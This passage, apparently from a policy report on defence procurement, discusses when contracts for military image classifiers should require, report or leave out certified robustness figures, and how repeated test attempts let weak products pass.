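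The waiver's end date follows a proposal by Richard and colleagues that evidence should come with expiry conditions and that a named owner should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They excluded classical machine learning, but the reasoning also applies to a classifier that its supplier keeps updating.

Repeated tests also give a weak product more chances to pass. A classifier with a true certified accuracy of 57 percent has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 600 on any one sample of 1,000 images. Over ten independent samples, its chance of passing at least once is about 26 percent. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts per release and require the evaluator to keep every result.

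### Require, report or leave out

A buyer should require a certificate when the input changes it covers match the threat and suppliers have shown that they can meet the required minimum without a serious loss of accuracy. A small network that advises an aircraft when to turn is a good candidate. A classifier that sees vehicles close up could also be a candidate for a patch certificate, if intelligence supports a limit on patch size.

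For many image classifiers, it would be better for a contract to ask suppliers to report certified accuracy without setting a pass mark or tying payment to it. Richard and colleagues use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of test and evaluation, whose purposes include understanding and improving a system as well as assuring that it is safe and fit for use. A reported figure would help with understanding and improvement by showing the buyer what suppliers can achieve on the mission's own sensor. A sudden fall between releases would also be a reason to look for an undeclared change. The supplier would have less reason to sacrifice ordinary accuracy to raise the figure, though it could still influence the next contract award.

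The contract should leave certificates out when the expected threats are nets, decoys and paint over the whole vehicle, when the system produces free text, or when the processor cannot run the certified version in time.
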